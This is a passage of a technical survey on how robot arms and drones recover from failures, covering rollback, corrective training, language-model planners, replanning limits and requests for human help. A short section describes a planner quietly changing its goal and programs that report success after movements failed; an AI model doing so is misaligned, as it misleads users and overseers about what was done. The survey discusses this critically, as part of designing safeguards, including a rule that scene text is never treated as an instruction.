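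Backtrack reverses the movements the arm actually made, which can differ from those the policy commanded. If the policy commanded the arm to move down five centimetres and the table stopped it after two, reversing the command would raise the arm three centimetres too far. The return is still approximate because the arm doesn't follow the reversed movements exactly either. After a retreat, the trigger stays off for a set number of steps so that the arm doesn't immediately retreat again. Any hazard stop has to stay on during this time.

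Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of their five sets of test runs on LIBERO-Long. The last column below covers the other two sets, so it is the fairer measure:

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Gain over all runs (points) | Net share of failures removed | Gain over runs not used to choose settings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 7.4 | 19.0% | 7.2 |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 1.6 | 30.3% | 0.7 |
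| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 7.1 | 48.2% | 7.4 |

A retreat can also cause a run to fail when it would have succeeded. Let F be the share of runs that fail without Backtrack and S the share that succeed. If Backtrack rescues a fraction c of the failures and causes a fraction b of the successes to fail, the success rate changes by cF − bS. On one of the easier LIBERO suites, π0.5 succeeded 124 times as often as it failed, so losing 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. The better the policy, the stronger the evidence behind an alarm should be before the arm retreats.

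Backtrack moves only the arm, so a ball that has rolled away stays where it is, and the arm may push it further on the way back. In their survey, Kim and colleagues give three conditions for rollback: progress must be reversible, the robot must be able to identify a valid earlier state, and it must be physically possible to return to that state.

A spill breaks the first of these conditions. If the arm knocks over a cup of water, moving the arm back doesn't refill the cup, so the policy would start again with an empty cup on a wet table. Kim and colleagues also point out that many failures during contact are irreversible, because too much force, even briefly, can permanently damage an object.

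A valid earlier state can be hard to identify if the trouble began before the alarm. For example, if the drawer starts to close at second 8 and the alarm sounds at second 10, a checkpoint saved at second 9 already records the drawer as partly closed. Kim and colleagues describe systems that return to explicit milestones or verified intermediate states, which reduces the risk of returning to a bad checkpoint.

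The way back can also become blocked. A person may have leaned over the table since the arm moved forward, and a recording of the arm's earlier movements can't show this. The robot must therefore check separately for people and obstacles throughout the retreat.

In LIBERO, Backtrack replays the gripper commands in reverse along with the arm movements, so a retreat past the moment of grasping reopens the gripper. This would rarely matter for a ball, but a fragile object such as a wine glass could fall a short distance or hit the table before the gripper opened, because the arm returns only approximately to where it picked the object up. It would be safer to end the retreat before it reaches the moment of grasping, or to put the glass down under normal control first.

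### Learning what to do from the failed state

After a rollback, the policy repeats the stage that failed, but nothing has taught it to perform that stage differently. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, train the policy to act from the failed state instead:

1. They run the policy 100 times. For each failed stage, they measure how far the object was from the gripper when the gripper closed, or from the target when it opened.
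2. They fit probability distributions to these errors, draw new errors from them and let the physics play out. This produces new failure states that resemble the real ones.
3. A motion planner in simulation, or a person operating a real arm, demonstrates a short correction from each state. The demonstration ends as soon as it has fixed the problem, for example when the grasp is stable.
4. The policy trains on these corrections as well as on normal demonstrations.

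During a run, a monitor compares the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target, mainly when the gripper closes or opens. If the gripper is slightly misaligned before a grasp, the robot adjusts it. If the grasp or placement has failed, the robot repeats that stage. In both cases, the same policy carries out a corrective instruction that GPT-4.1 wrote at the start of the task.

Xiao and colleagues compared CARE with rollback on three simulated tasks for two or three arms, using the same monitor for both. When the monitor detected a deviation, the rollback version returned to the end of the previous stage and resumed its normal instructions. The average success rate was 39.7% for π0 alone, 45.7% with rollback and 64.0% with CARE.

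Rollback therefore helped only a little, but part of CARE's lead comes from its training. The rollback version had trained on extra normal demonstrations, while CARE had trained on the same number of corrections. For two of the three tasks, other tests in the paper help separate the effect of the training from that of the corrective instructions:

| Version of π0 | Trained on corrections? | Lifting a pot | Placing two shoes |
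|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | No | 57% | 14% |
| Monitor and corrective instructions | No | 58% | 22% |
| Monitor and rollback | No | 67% | 18% |
| Policy alone | Yes | 62% | 33% |
| Monitor and corrective instructions (CARE) | Yes | 91% | 40% |

Without training on corrections, the corrective instructions averaged 40% on these tasks and rollback averaged 42.5%. Training on corrections alone averaged 47.5%, and CARE averaged 65.5%. The instructions seem to help much more once the policy has practised the corrections, so rollback is still a reasonable choice for a policy that can't be retrained. However, rollback might do less well on a real arm if the simulator moved the objects back as well as the arm.

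Corrections also work less well when a failure takes several steps to fix. Xiao and colleagues tested recovery from simple failures, such as a missed grasp, and hard ones, such as a dropped or tipped object or a blocked target. π0 with CARE recovered in 57.2% of the simple trials and 21.2% of the hard ones. With the same corrective training but without the monitor and instructions, π0 recovered in 38.8% of the simple trials and 15.8% of the hard ones.

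The training failures should resemble those the robot will encounter. Over five tasks, CARE succeeded in 56.6% of runs when its training errors followed the distribution of the policy's own failures, and in 44.4% when Xiao and colleagues spread the same number of errors evenly over the same range. Some failures may have no learned correction. *ReCoVLA* (2026) describes a robot with a library of corrections for failures it encountered in simulation. If the robot's VLM detects a failure of any other kind, the original policy continues, so an unfamiliar failure needs a different recovery routine.

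Another approach changes the policy's target. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) proposes giving a frozen policy a pre-generated image of a milestone to guide it back to the task. The method requires a policy that already uses images of the future to choose its actions.

### Staging the arm for a frozen policy

A robot can also move to a state that the policy handles well, even one it hasn't visited in the current run. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language-model planner that has a small set of commands. Conventional motion control carries out commands such as moving to a point or rotating the wrist. Another command briefly runs the frozen VLA for contact tasks, such as grasping a milk carton or opening a drawer.

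Suppose the ball has rolled to a corner of the table where no demonstration began. The planner locates it with a depth camera, moves the gripper just above it and calls the policy, which starts from a view much like the one just before a normal grasp. The call ends when a stop condition is met, such as the ball leaving the table, or when the policy has run its maximum number of action chunks. The planner then checks the result and either continues or repositions the arm for another attempt.

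Zhang and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Pro, which swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction's target. The frozen policy succeeded in 50.0% of runs alone, 72.1% with the coding agent Codex as planner and 82.4% with Claude Code. On standard LIBERO, where the policy usually starts from familiar states, adding Claude Code raised success only from 95.3% to 96.0%. Staging doesn't account for the whole gain on LIBERO-Pro, because the planner also identifies which object the instruction refers to.

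The planner has to learn where the policy works. Before the tests, it practised each task from one starting arrangement, could reset the scene after mistakes, and saved the sequence that worked. On one group of tasks with swapped objects, Claude Code reached 87% with this saved experience. Without it, Claude Code reached 31%, compared with 42% for the policy alone, so a planner that doesn't know the policy's strengths can do worse than no planner.

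Staging with a planner can also be slow. In a separate comparison on LIBERO-Pro, Codex succeeded in 78.5% of runs with its reasoning set to high, but planning took 529 seconds on average. A faster mode replays a saved sequence of commands, updates the target positions from the current images and allows a limited number of retries. It succeeded in 72.6% of runs, but Zhang and colleagues chose the saved sequences by their success on the same test cases, which probably inflates the result. The faster mode can't perform a recovery that isn't in the saved sequence.

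### Limiting retries and checking the object

In the Harness VLA tests, success rose quickly over the first few calls to the policy and then levelled off. A simple model with invented numbers produces the same shape. Suppose 60% of failures are slips that each retry fixes with probability 0.7, and the other 40% have a cause that retrying can't remove, such as a ball too wide for the gripper. The share of failures fixed after n retries is

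0.6 × (1 − 0.3ⁿ)

This gives 42% after one retry, 55% after two, 58% after three and just under 60% after four. The fourth retry adds only about one percentage point, but each further attempt could push the ball off the table. CARE repeats a failed stage until the result passes its check or the retries run out, in which case it treats the recovery as a failure. A robot in a kitchen would then have to escalate.

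Retries also need a check on the object, because the arm can complete every movement correctly with nothing in the gripper. CARE tries the grasp again if any of these conditions holds:

‖g − o‖ > δ, or n₁ · n₂ ≥ 0, or w ≤ ε

Here g is the centre of the grasp, o the centre of the object and w the width of the gripper opening. The vectors n₁ and n₂ point outwards from the surfaces under the two fingertips. In a firm grasp they point in roughly opposite directions, so n₁ · n₂ is negative. If the gripper has closed on nothing, w is no greater than ε, a limit based on how far the gripper can close. If it has closed on the drawer handle instead of the ball, w may be normal but g will be too far from o. After a placement, CARE measures the distance between the object and its target, so opening the gripper in the right place doesn't count as success if the ball has bounced out.

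Zhang and colleagues' planner uses a simpler test. If the gripper closes and the object doesn't move with it, the grasp was empty. In one simulated run, the gripper failed to pick up a box of cream cheese. The planner detected this while the gripper was moving to a basket, and sent it back to try again.

These checks can also be wrong. CARE's monitor was right 93.2% of the time on average over 11 tasks. If its errors were independent, six checks in a row would all be right about 66% of the time. A false failure detection could make the robot let go of a ball it was holding securely.

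### When to return control to the policy

A low anomaly score after recovery doesn't prove that the task is back on course. RC-NF receives the motion of the arm and objects and the identity of the task, but not how much of the task is complete. A low score means that the recent motion resembles part of a successful run, which may not be the part the robot should be doing. In the furniture experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the policies that hovered over a table leg kept repeating a familiar approach, and a monitor like RC-NF could score every approach as normal.

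Other monitors can also miss a lack of progress. *FastHarness* (2026) describes a system that reviews a policy's proposed actions at intervals that depend on how the run is going. In one clothes-folding run, it reviewed the actions 20 times without starting a recovery, and the task failed.

When a bottle slipped from the gripper in another task, the same system returned control gradually. It reviewed every action chunk from step 459 while the robot approached and regrasped the bottle, went back to its normal review schedule at step 509 and resumed automatic execution at step 534. Backtrack is less cautious because the policy takes over again once a retreat reaches its maximum length, even if the estimated probability of failure is still high.

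A stricter rule would return control only when all of the following hold, although none of these works tests the full combination:

- The anomaly score has stayed below the lower threshold for longer than the period it covers, so it no longer includes the recovery movement.
- The preconditions of the remaining work hold, including an open drawer.
- The arm and object are in a state from which the policy usually succeeds.
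- No person or obstacle is in the way.

Engineers can find out which states the policy handles by starting it in disturbed states and recording whether it finishes the original task, as *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) does.

The robot should also keep its count of attempts after it returns control, and reset the count only when the object shows progress, such as the ball reaching the drawer. If a normal score reset the count, the robot could drop the ball, return to its starting pose and try again indefinitely, with every attempt counted as the first.

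## Handing the problem to a planner

When the drawer closes while the gripper holds the ball, the robot needs steps that weren't in its old plan. A planner can supply them, but slowly. In *VLCP* (2026), where a VLM rewrites the robot's control program from fresh images, each replan took a median of 18.8 seconds. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel almost two metres in that time, so a model this slow can't steer a moving robot. The robot first has to reach a state where it can wait safely, and the planner needs enough information to produce a usable plan in one reply.

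### From the alarm to the next movement

With the closed drawer, the handover could go as follows:

1. The robot stops, discards the remaining actions in its chunk and keeps its grip on the ball. If the ball is pressing against the drawer, the arm backs off until the contact ends.
2. The robot sends the planner the goal, the evidence and a list of permitted actions.
3. The planner returns new steps: put the ball on the table, open the drawer, pick the ball up and place it inside.
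4. A separate program checks that the robot can carry out each step and that the plan ends with the ball in the drawer.
5. The robot takes a new image, confirms that the scene still matches the one the planner saw, and starts moving.

Auriga, the system described in *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI Technical Team, 2026), follows most of this sequence in simulation, with GPT-6 Astra as the planner. After each movement, Auriga compares the gripper's actual position and orientation with the planned ones. By default, the robot stops and holds its pose if they differ by more than 10 millimetres or 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), but the planner can change these limits for each movement. After a stop, the planner receives a new camera view and a report of which movement failed, how large the error was and which movements didn't run.

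When the model proposes a new sequence, Auriga computes the whole trajectory and draws it on the camera image before the robot moves. In a test with 50 runs, removing this preview reduced successes from 42 to 36. The preview also shows how long a plan will take. In one run, the robot had 55 control steps left to turn a block the right way round. The model's first two plans would have taken 95 and 57 steps, so it shortened the route and finished in 51.

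The simulator paused while the model generated each response, so Auriga didn't need the fifth step, but a real robot would. An average run took 18.8 minutes and 47.5 model calls, or about 24 seconds per call including the robot's movements. In a kitchen, someone could reopen the drawer or put a cup in front of it in that time, and a plan that was correct when written would no longer work.

### What the planner needs to know

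For the closed drawer, the message could contain:

| Part of the message | Example | Likely problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, word for word | "Put the blue ball into the open drawer" | The planner solves an easier task |
| Completed subtasks and their present state | Ball picked up, still in the gripper | The planner repeats finished work or relies on work that has come undone |
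| Steps not yet carried out | Place the ball | The planner rewrites steps that still work |
| Contradicted assumption | The drawer was open at second 6 and closed at second 8 | The planner blames the grasp |
| Current images and the last few seconds of video | The arm bumped the drawer | The planner can't tell who or what closed it |
| Earlier attempts | None | The planner proposes something that has already failed |
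| Permitted actions | May open this drawer, may not move glasses | The plan includes a step the user doesn't allow |

Existing systems send the planner different parts of this list. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a planning system for manufacturing, sends the failed action, the state before it, a log of recent actions, an error code and the current state of the scene. It then prompts the model to diagnose the cause and write a plan that achieves the original goal. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the planner also receives the conditions that the failed stage violated and the strategies the robot has already tried.

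When a long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, the system drops the oldest messages, which usually include the instruction. *VLCP* avoids this by keeping the goal in a fixed part of the prompt, separate from the conversation.

*MotorMind* (2026) tells its planner to write only the remaining steps and leave out finished ones. This prevents the robot from repeating work, but sometimes a finished step has to be repeated. If the robot opened the drawer and it has since closed, the robot has to open it again. The message to the planner should therefore report which steps the robot has completed and whether their results still hold ("drawer closed, ball in gripper").

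### Repairing a plan or starting again

The planner can keep the part of the old plan that still works or discard the whole plan. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026) compares the two approaches using a search program that chooses the actions and the grasps and trajectories for each. The robots have to discover some facts by touch, for example by pulling a drawer to find out whether it is locked. The robot starts with a plan in which the drawer opens and revises the plan if it doesn't.

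Before each action, the robot updates its record of the scene and removes any later actions that can no longer work. It then checks the preconditions of the next remaining action. If they don't hold, it searches for a *bridge*, a short sequence of actions that makes them true. If it can't find one, it tries to build a bridge to a later action in the plan, and it plans from scratch only when every attempt fails. For the closed drawer, a bridge could be to put the ball down, open the drawer and pick the ball up again. The old plan would then resume at "place the ball".

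Yuan and Holladay ran each method 160 times in simulation, on four kinds of task with an easy and a hard version of each. The repair method completed 152 runs and replanning from scratch completed 145. On the easy versions the two were almost level (77 and 78 out of 80), so the difference comes from the hard ones:

| Hard task | Runs completed, repair | Runs completed, from scratch | Planning time during the run, repair | Planning time during the run, from scratch |
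|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects that may be fixed in place | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 54 s | 527 s |
| Sorting pens that may be dry | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 s | 99 s |
| Storing objects in drawers that may be locked | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 100 s | 235 s |
| Emptying and moving containers | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 22 s | 237 s |

Most of the advantage in completed runs comes from the containers, but repair saved planning time on all four tasks, counting only the runs in which both methods succeeded. A repaired plan can be slightly longer than a new one because it can keep steps that a new plan would leave out. On the hard drawer task, the robot carried out an average of 23 actions with repair and 20 without.

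On the easy drawer task, replanning from scratch was faster overall, taking 146 seconds rather than 181. However, 24 seconds of that 35-second difference came from the initial plan, which both methods produce in the same way, so much of the difference is probably chance.

Repair is also less useful near the end of a task. In the 152 successful runs, the program gave up on a bridge and planned from scratch only 14 times, mostly when few steps of the old plan were left to rejoin. The blue-ball task is short, so a robot that has already picked up the ball would gain little from keeping the rest of its plan.

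In another test, Yuan and Holladay either moved an object to a random place during the run or made some of the robot's attempts to pick things up fail. The repair method completed all 10 runs across the two conditions. This is encouraging, but a method that succeeds 75% of the time would still complete all 10 about 6% of the time. The test also used an easy version of one task and didn't include replanning from scratch, so it doesn't show whether repair handles such disturbances better than replanning does.

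A bridge can also rejoin the plan in the wrong place, because the program aims only for the preconditions of one action. Suppose the program runs out of time while looking for a bridge to "place the ball" and looks for one to "close the drawer" instead. That action needs only an open drawer and an empty gripper, so the robot could leave the ball on the table, open the drawer and shut it again. It would then detect that it hadn't achieved the goal and make a new plan. The lists described earlier, which are built backwards from the goal, would prevent this because they also require the ball to be in the drawer at that point.

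### Changing only what has failed

A planner that keeps most of the old plan still has to decide how much to change. In Auriga, the model identifies the assumption that turned out to be false and revises only what depended on it. In one simulated kitchen, the robot had to take a straw from a drawer and put it in a glass. It couldn't grasp the first drawer's handle from above because the gripper hit the counter. The model kept the same drawer as its target but had the gripper reach for the handle from the front.

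The drawer opened, but it was empty. This time the approach had worked and the choice of drawer was wrong, so the model used the same approach on the next drawer. The goal of putting the straw in the glass never changed. If the model had treated the blocked handle as evidence that it had chosen the wrong drawer, it might have had the same trouble at every drawer in the kitchen.

*Bridging Task Planning and Execution* uses a similar rule. If the failure comes from one property of an action, the system adjusts that property and repeats the stage. It replans the remaining stages only when a local repair isn't enough.

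On RoboDojo, a suite of 42 simulated tasks, Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of runs, compared with 22.5% for the same model using the benchmark's standard controls. The difference doesn't show how much the careful revisions contributed, because Auriga also gave the model better measurements of the scene and previews of its movements, and set it to reason for longer.

### Preparing for the delay

An arm can usually hold still while it waits for a plan, but a drone or a car may have to keep moving. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by combining a fast model with a slower one. The fast model converts a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal runs. This takes a few hundredths of a second. If the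 scene looks unusual, the slower model, a large language model, decides whether the robot can carry on or should use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field.

While the robot waits for the language model's answer, it must remain able to reach every fallback. Its controller therefore plans a route to each one and requires all the routes to share their first K time steps, where K is the longest delay it expects. The robot follows this shared part while it waits, and can still reach any of the fallbacks at the end of it. In a drone simulation, K corresponded to 1.5 seconds, during which the drone slowed down and descended.

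When its planning allowed for the delay, the drone reached the fallback chosen by the language model in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in 23% of scenarios with an earlier method that planned fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% when it began planning only after detecting the danger. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right fallback. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the aircraft needed to respond 90% of the time.

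The method's guarantee also depends on K being long enough. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning over a network connection, replies took 18.9 seconds on average, more than twelve times the delay in the simulation. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would fly 47 metres in that time. An engineer would have to set K from the slowest replies the system is likely to receive, and some fallbacks may not stay within reach that long.

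FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does most of its slow reasoning before the alarm. An engineer first writes general fallback ideas, such as "land on an empty flat roof". During normal flight, a VLM finds places in the camera image that fit the description, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists hazards that might occur in the area, such as high temperature or injury to a worker.

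FORTRESS then needs a quick way to recognise those hazards. It measures the distance between the embedding of a hazard and the embedding of whatever is near a given point, and calculates

danger = threshold − distance

A positive value means the point is unsafe. The threshold comes from descriptions of safe scenes. For example, if 95% of them lie at least 0.30 from "worker injury", the threshold is 0.30. If "person on a ladder" lies at a distance of 0.22, the danger is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, and the robot should keep away. A ladder alone or a person alone could still count as safe.

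When the monitor raises an alarm, a conventional path planner looks for a route to one of the stored places that avoids both unsafe points and collisions. If it can't find one, it tries the next place. On the drone's small onboard computer, the steps took the following times:

| Step | When it happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List hazards | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
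| Set the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check for hazards | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan the route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second travels more than three metres during the 1.3-second response to an alarm, which Ganai and colleagues describe as instantaneous. The robot needs something safe to do in the meantime, such as braking or following a shared route like the one in the 2024 design.

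In a city simulator, FORTRESS produced safe routes to a rooftop in more than 90% of cases. It failed only when every roof had something unsafe on it. A version of the 2024 planner that avoided collisions but not other hazards sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. A method that kept its distance from every detected object often found no route. On real hardware, the drone landed on a roof garden and avoided a burning building, a construction site and a rooftop car park. This was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate.

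The evidence for the hazard check is less convincing. Its best balanced accuracy was 0.97 for descriptions of scenes around a boat, 0.90 for a car and 0.90 for a real four-legged robot in a room under construction. OpenAI's o3-mini, asked directly whether each scene was safe, scored 0.83, 0.83 and 0.87, and took about three seconds per answer. But each of the three best results came from a different embedding model, and none of those models beat o3-mini on all three tests. On the four-legged robot's data, the two models that did best on the other tests scored only 0.73 and 0.66. An engineer would have to test several embedding models on data from the robot's own surroundings, including examples of real hazards, before relying on one.

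FORTRESS has not been tested on a robot arm, but the same division of work could help with the ball. While the arm approaches the drawer, a VLM could pick out two clear patches of table and mark the area around a wine glass as unsafe. If the drawer then closed, a fast path planner could put the ball down on one patch while the slow planner worked out how to reopen the drawer. This would save time, because the new plan has to start with putting the ball down anyway. The robot would still have to check that the patch was clear, since someone could have put a cup there after the VLM chose it.

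### A plan based on a misread scene

A planner can produce a logical plan that fails because it is based on the wrong state of the scene. If it assumes the ball is still in the gripper when the ball has fallen behind a cup, the robot will open the drawer and have nothing to put inside. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) instructs its planner to avoid several mistakes of this kind. For example, the instructions state that a completed command doesn't prove that the subtask is complete, and that stored images show earlier states of the scene.

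A plan is more useful if it states what each step should change. Otherwise, as *PLanAR* (2026) points out, it is difficult to verify that an action worked or to decide when to replan. For "open the drawer", the expected change might be a gap of at least 15 centimetres between the drawer front and the cabinet. The robot can check for this change by comparing images from before and after the step, which also helps it distinguish a drawer it opened from one that was already open.

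In one of the Auriga runs, the robot had to turn off a stove. It turned the knob until the handle was horizontal, which looks like the "off" position, but the flame was still burning. The model detected the flame and turned the knob further. A check on the handle's angle alone would have passed, so the expected change should describe the result the user cares about wherever possible.

A program that controls the robot can also report success after a failure. StellarEdge tested a version of Auriga in which the model wrote programs that moved the robot without reporting back on each movement. Three of the 120 movements stopped early, but the programs all ended as if nothing had gone wrong, one of them after issuing eight more commands. This version succeeded in 20 of 30 runs, while the full system succeeded in all 30. The test version also lacked the previews, so the missing reports may explain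 only part of the difference.

### Replanning without end

Suppose the cabinet tilts slightly, so the drawer slides shut whenever the robot lets go. The robot follows the planner's instructions to put the ball down, open the drawer and pick the ball up, but by then the drawer has closed again. Every new plan is valid for the scene given to the planner, so checking the plan alone would never reveal the fault. The planner can break the loop only if its input includes the fact that the drawer has already closed once after the robot opened it.

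*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that keep a written record of events like this. After a failed grasp, a robot with the record could note that it hadn't secured the object, reopen the gripper and try again, while a robot without it could remain stuck until its time ran out. Auriga also warns the model when a new movement returns to a place where an earlier one failed.

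Records don't always lead quickly to a better plan. In another Auriga run, the robot's arm pushed a drawer inwards while reaching into it for a knife. The model decided to reopen the drawer and approach from above with more clearance, but the arm kept pushing the drawer in. The model made about ten more attempts before it opened the drawer fully and approached from the side, which worked, but in a kitchen a person would probably have stepped in much earlier.

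Some attempts also make the problem harder. One robot had to stack three bowls, and the third ended up tilted. When the arm lifted that bowl to straighten it, the other two came up with it, and the stack slipped and rolled onto its side. The robot used its remaining 236 steps trying to set the stack upright, without success.

Replanning must therefore have a limit, but the limits in these studies would be too high for a home. Yuan and Holladay allowed up to two minutes to search for a bridge, up to 15 minutes to plan from scratch and two hours for a whole run. In the kitchen tests, Auriga could make up to 100 model requests per run. Of its 67 failed runs, 23 used all 100, and the other 44 ended after the model had taken no action for several turns.

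A home robot could allow two new plans per problem and about a minute of total waiting, and stop sooner if the same precondition is still false after both attempts. These limits are a starting point that an engineer would have to adjust to the task. With the tilted cabinet, the robot would stop and ask for help after the drawer closed for the third time.

### When the planner changes the goal

A planner can make a difficult task easier to complete by changing the goal. In Yuan and Holladay's drawer tests, if a drawer is locked, the program removes the objects meant for it from the goal and leaves them on the table, and the run can still count as complete. This is reasonable because the researchers chose that rule in advance. If a language-model planner made the same change without permission, the robot could report success while the objects were still on the table.

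A fixed copy of the instruction in the prompt keeps the goal in the planner's input but can't stop the planner from writing a plan that leads to a different result. It is safer to store the goal outside the planner and have a separate program compare it with the expected result of every new plan. The planner can propose changing the goal, and the robot can then apply the earlier rule for deciding whether to involve a person. The planner must never treat text visible in the scene, such as a label on the drawer, as an instruction.

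The goal can also change when the planner passes a subtask to the part of the system that carries it out. In *MotorMind*, that part receives only the wording of the subtask and a criterion for success. If the planner shortens "put the blue ball in the drawer" to "put the ball away", the robot could leave a red ball in a bowl and still meet the criterion. The program that checks the plan should therefore also check that the wording of each subtask keeps details such as the ball's colour and where it belongs.

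## Handing the problem to a human operator

A robot sometimes needs information that isn't in the camera image or the plan. If someone shuts the drawer where the robot was going to put a ball, for example, only the user knows whether the ball should still go there. A person may also recognise something the robot can't, or steer the arm out of a position it can't leave by itself. But people answer slowly, make mistakes and may be busy with another robot, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask and something safe to do until the answer arrives.

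### Four kinds of request

A robot can ask a person to clarify the goal, confirm a proposed action, approve a risk or take control. Each request needs different information on the person's screen:

| Request | When it fits | Example | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the goal | The user could want more than one thing | "You closed the drawer. Should I still put the ball in it?" | The original instruction, what has changed and the options |
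| Confirm an action | The robot has a plan but is unsure of a fact behind it | "Is this the right drawer to open?" | Current images with the planned movement drawn on them |
| Approve a risk | The plan is clear but could do harm or exceed the robot's permissions | "May I move the wine glass to reach the ball?" | What could go wrong and what the robot would do instead |
| Take control | The robot has no action that is likely to work | The ball is stuck behind the drawer | Live video, the state of the gripper and the limits on speed and force |

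Questions about the goal have to go to the user, because a remote operator can check which drawer is open or steer the arm but can only guess what the user wants.

Companies that run driverless vehicles use similar requests. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven of them questions about their remote assistance. Aurora's trucks send requests for advice about situations such as an unusual road closure (Aurora, 2026). Motional's cars stop and send a description of the situation with a proposed plan, and a person can approve the plan or suggest another path. Staff at May Mobility can approve driving choices that go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, which is closer to approving a risk.

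Direct control is the most tightly limited form of help. Tesla's operators can drive a car directly only as a last resort, starting at or near a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles per hour. The car also checks the connection quality first. Delay is a good reason for such limits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of about 250 milliseconds each way between its cars and its assistants abroad. With that delay, a robot arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel five centimetres between taking an image and receiving a command based on it, even if the operator reacted instantly.

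### Asking when several plans remain plausible

Much of the later work on when to ask builds on KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It works with a robot whose planner is a large language model:

1. The model proposes four different next steps, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E serve as scores.
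3. As in Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering, which later extended the method to a policy's movements, the options that reach a calibrated cut-off form a set. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks a person to choose.

The letters matter because a model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. A single letter avoids this problem.

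A higher cut-off means fewer questions. Suppose the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl scores 0.55 and a metal one 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.3 the robot asks which bowl to use, but with 0.4 it takes the plastic one without asking.

Ren and colleagues choose the cut-off by conformal calibration, so that the set contains the right option in, say, 85% of new cases. If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot chooses the right plan at least 85% of the time. The calibration examples may be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues use a formula to set a higher target. With 400 examples, the target must be about 89% to give 99% confidence of reaching 85%.

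KnowNo was tested on two real robots, an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences and a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

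KnowNo reached its target in both tests, but it asked for help in most trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a household robot might ask less often. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the planner, KnowNo still met the 85% target in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them. A weaker planner therefore takes more of people's time, but the share of correct plans still meets the target as long as the calibration examples resemble the robot's real work.

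In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76%, because the arm sometimes failed to carry it out. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It also assumes that the text given to the planner fully describes the scene. If that text still lists the drawer as open after it has closed, the planner could assign high confidence to a single wrong option, and the robot would not ask for help.

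### Asking when the policy is unsure

A VLA outputs movements, not a list of options that a person could choose from. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looks for signs of uncertainty in the movements themselves. Its policy, π0-FAST, generates each action chunk as a series of *tokens*, much as a language model generates text, and assigns a probability to every possible token before picking one.

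INSIGHT records four numbers for each token. The first is the entropy of the probabilities, and the second is the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is high when the policy picks a token it gave a low probability. The other two come from the raw scores behind the probabilities, and estimate how much uncertainty is due to ambiguity in the situation and how much is due to the limits of the model. A small network takes the numbers for every token in the chunk, in order, and outputs a help score between 0 and 1.

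Karli and colleagues trained this network in two ways. For one version, an annotator marked every step at which the policy's action made no progress on the task. For the other, they gave only the outcome of each run, as in Hide-and-Seek. As a comparison, they used conformal calibration to set a single threshold on entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. They tested all three on 160 runs in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot, and used the annotator's marks as the standard:

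| Method | Steps needing help that triggered a request | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on marked steps | 78% | 80% |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes | 19% | 85% |
| Calibrated entropy threshold | 82% | 32% |

The entropy threshold stayed within its limit on missed requests, missing only 18% of the steps that needed help. But about two in three of its requests were unnecessary, because that limit doesn't apply to false requests. The order of the tokens' uncertainties evidently contains information that a single summary number loses.

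The version trained on outcomes misses most of the marked steps, which matters less if one request is enough to save a run. In a separate timing test, it averaged 1.6 requests per failed run and 0.1 per successful run. The version trained on marked steps averaged 7.1 and 0.7, and it made its first request earlier in failed runs, at step 5.6 on average compared with 7.9. The robot would have to combine repeated requests about the same failure into a single open request so that a person doesn't receive seven messages about it.

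Both versions did worse when Karli and colleagues repositioned objects or introduced new ones, but the version trained on marked steps held up better. It also transferred surprisingly well to 500 simulated runs by a separately trained copy of π0-FAST. After training on all the real runs, it did almost as well as a version trained in the simulator, though that version was fairly easy to match because it had learned only from outcomes.

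INSIGHT's help score, like an anomaly score, doesn't indicate what has gone wrong, so the robot would still have to check the instruction's preconditions before choosing among the four requests.

### A signal that measures its own noise

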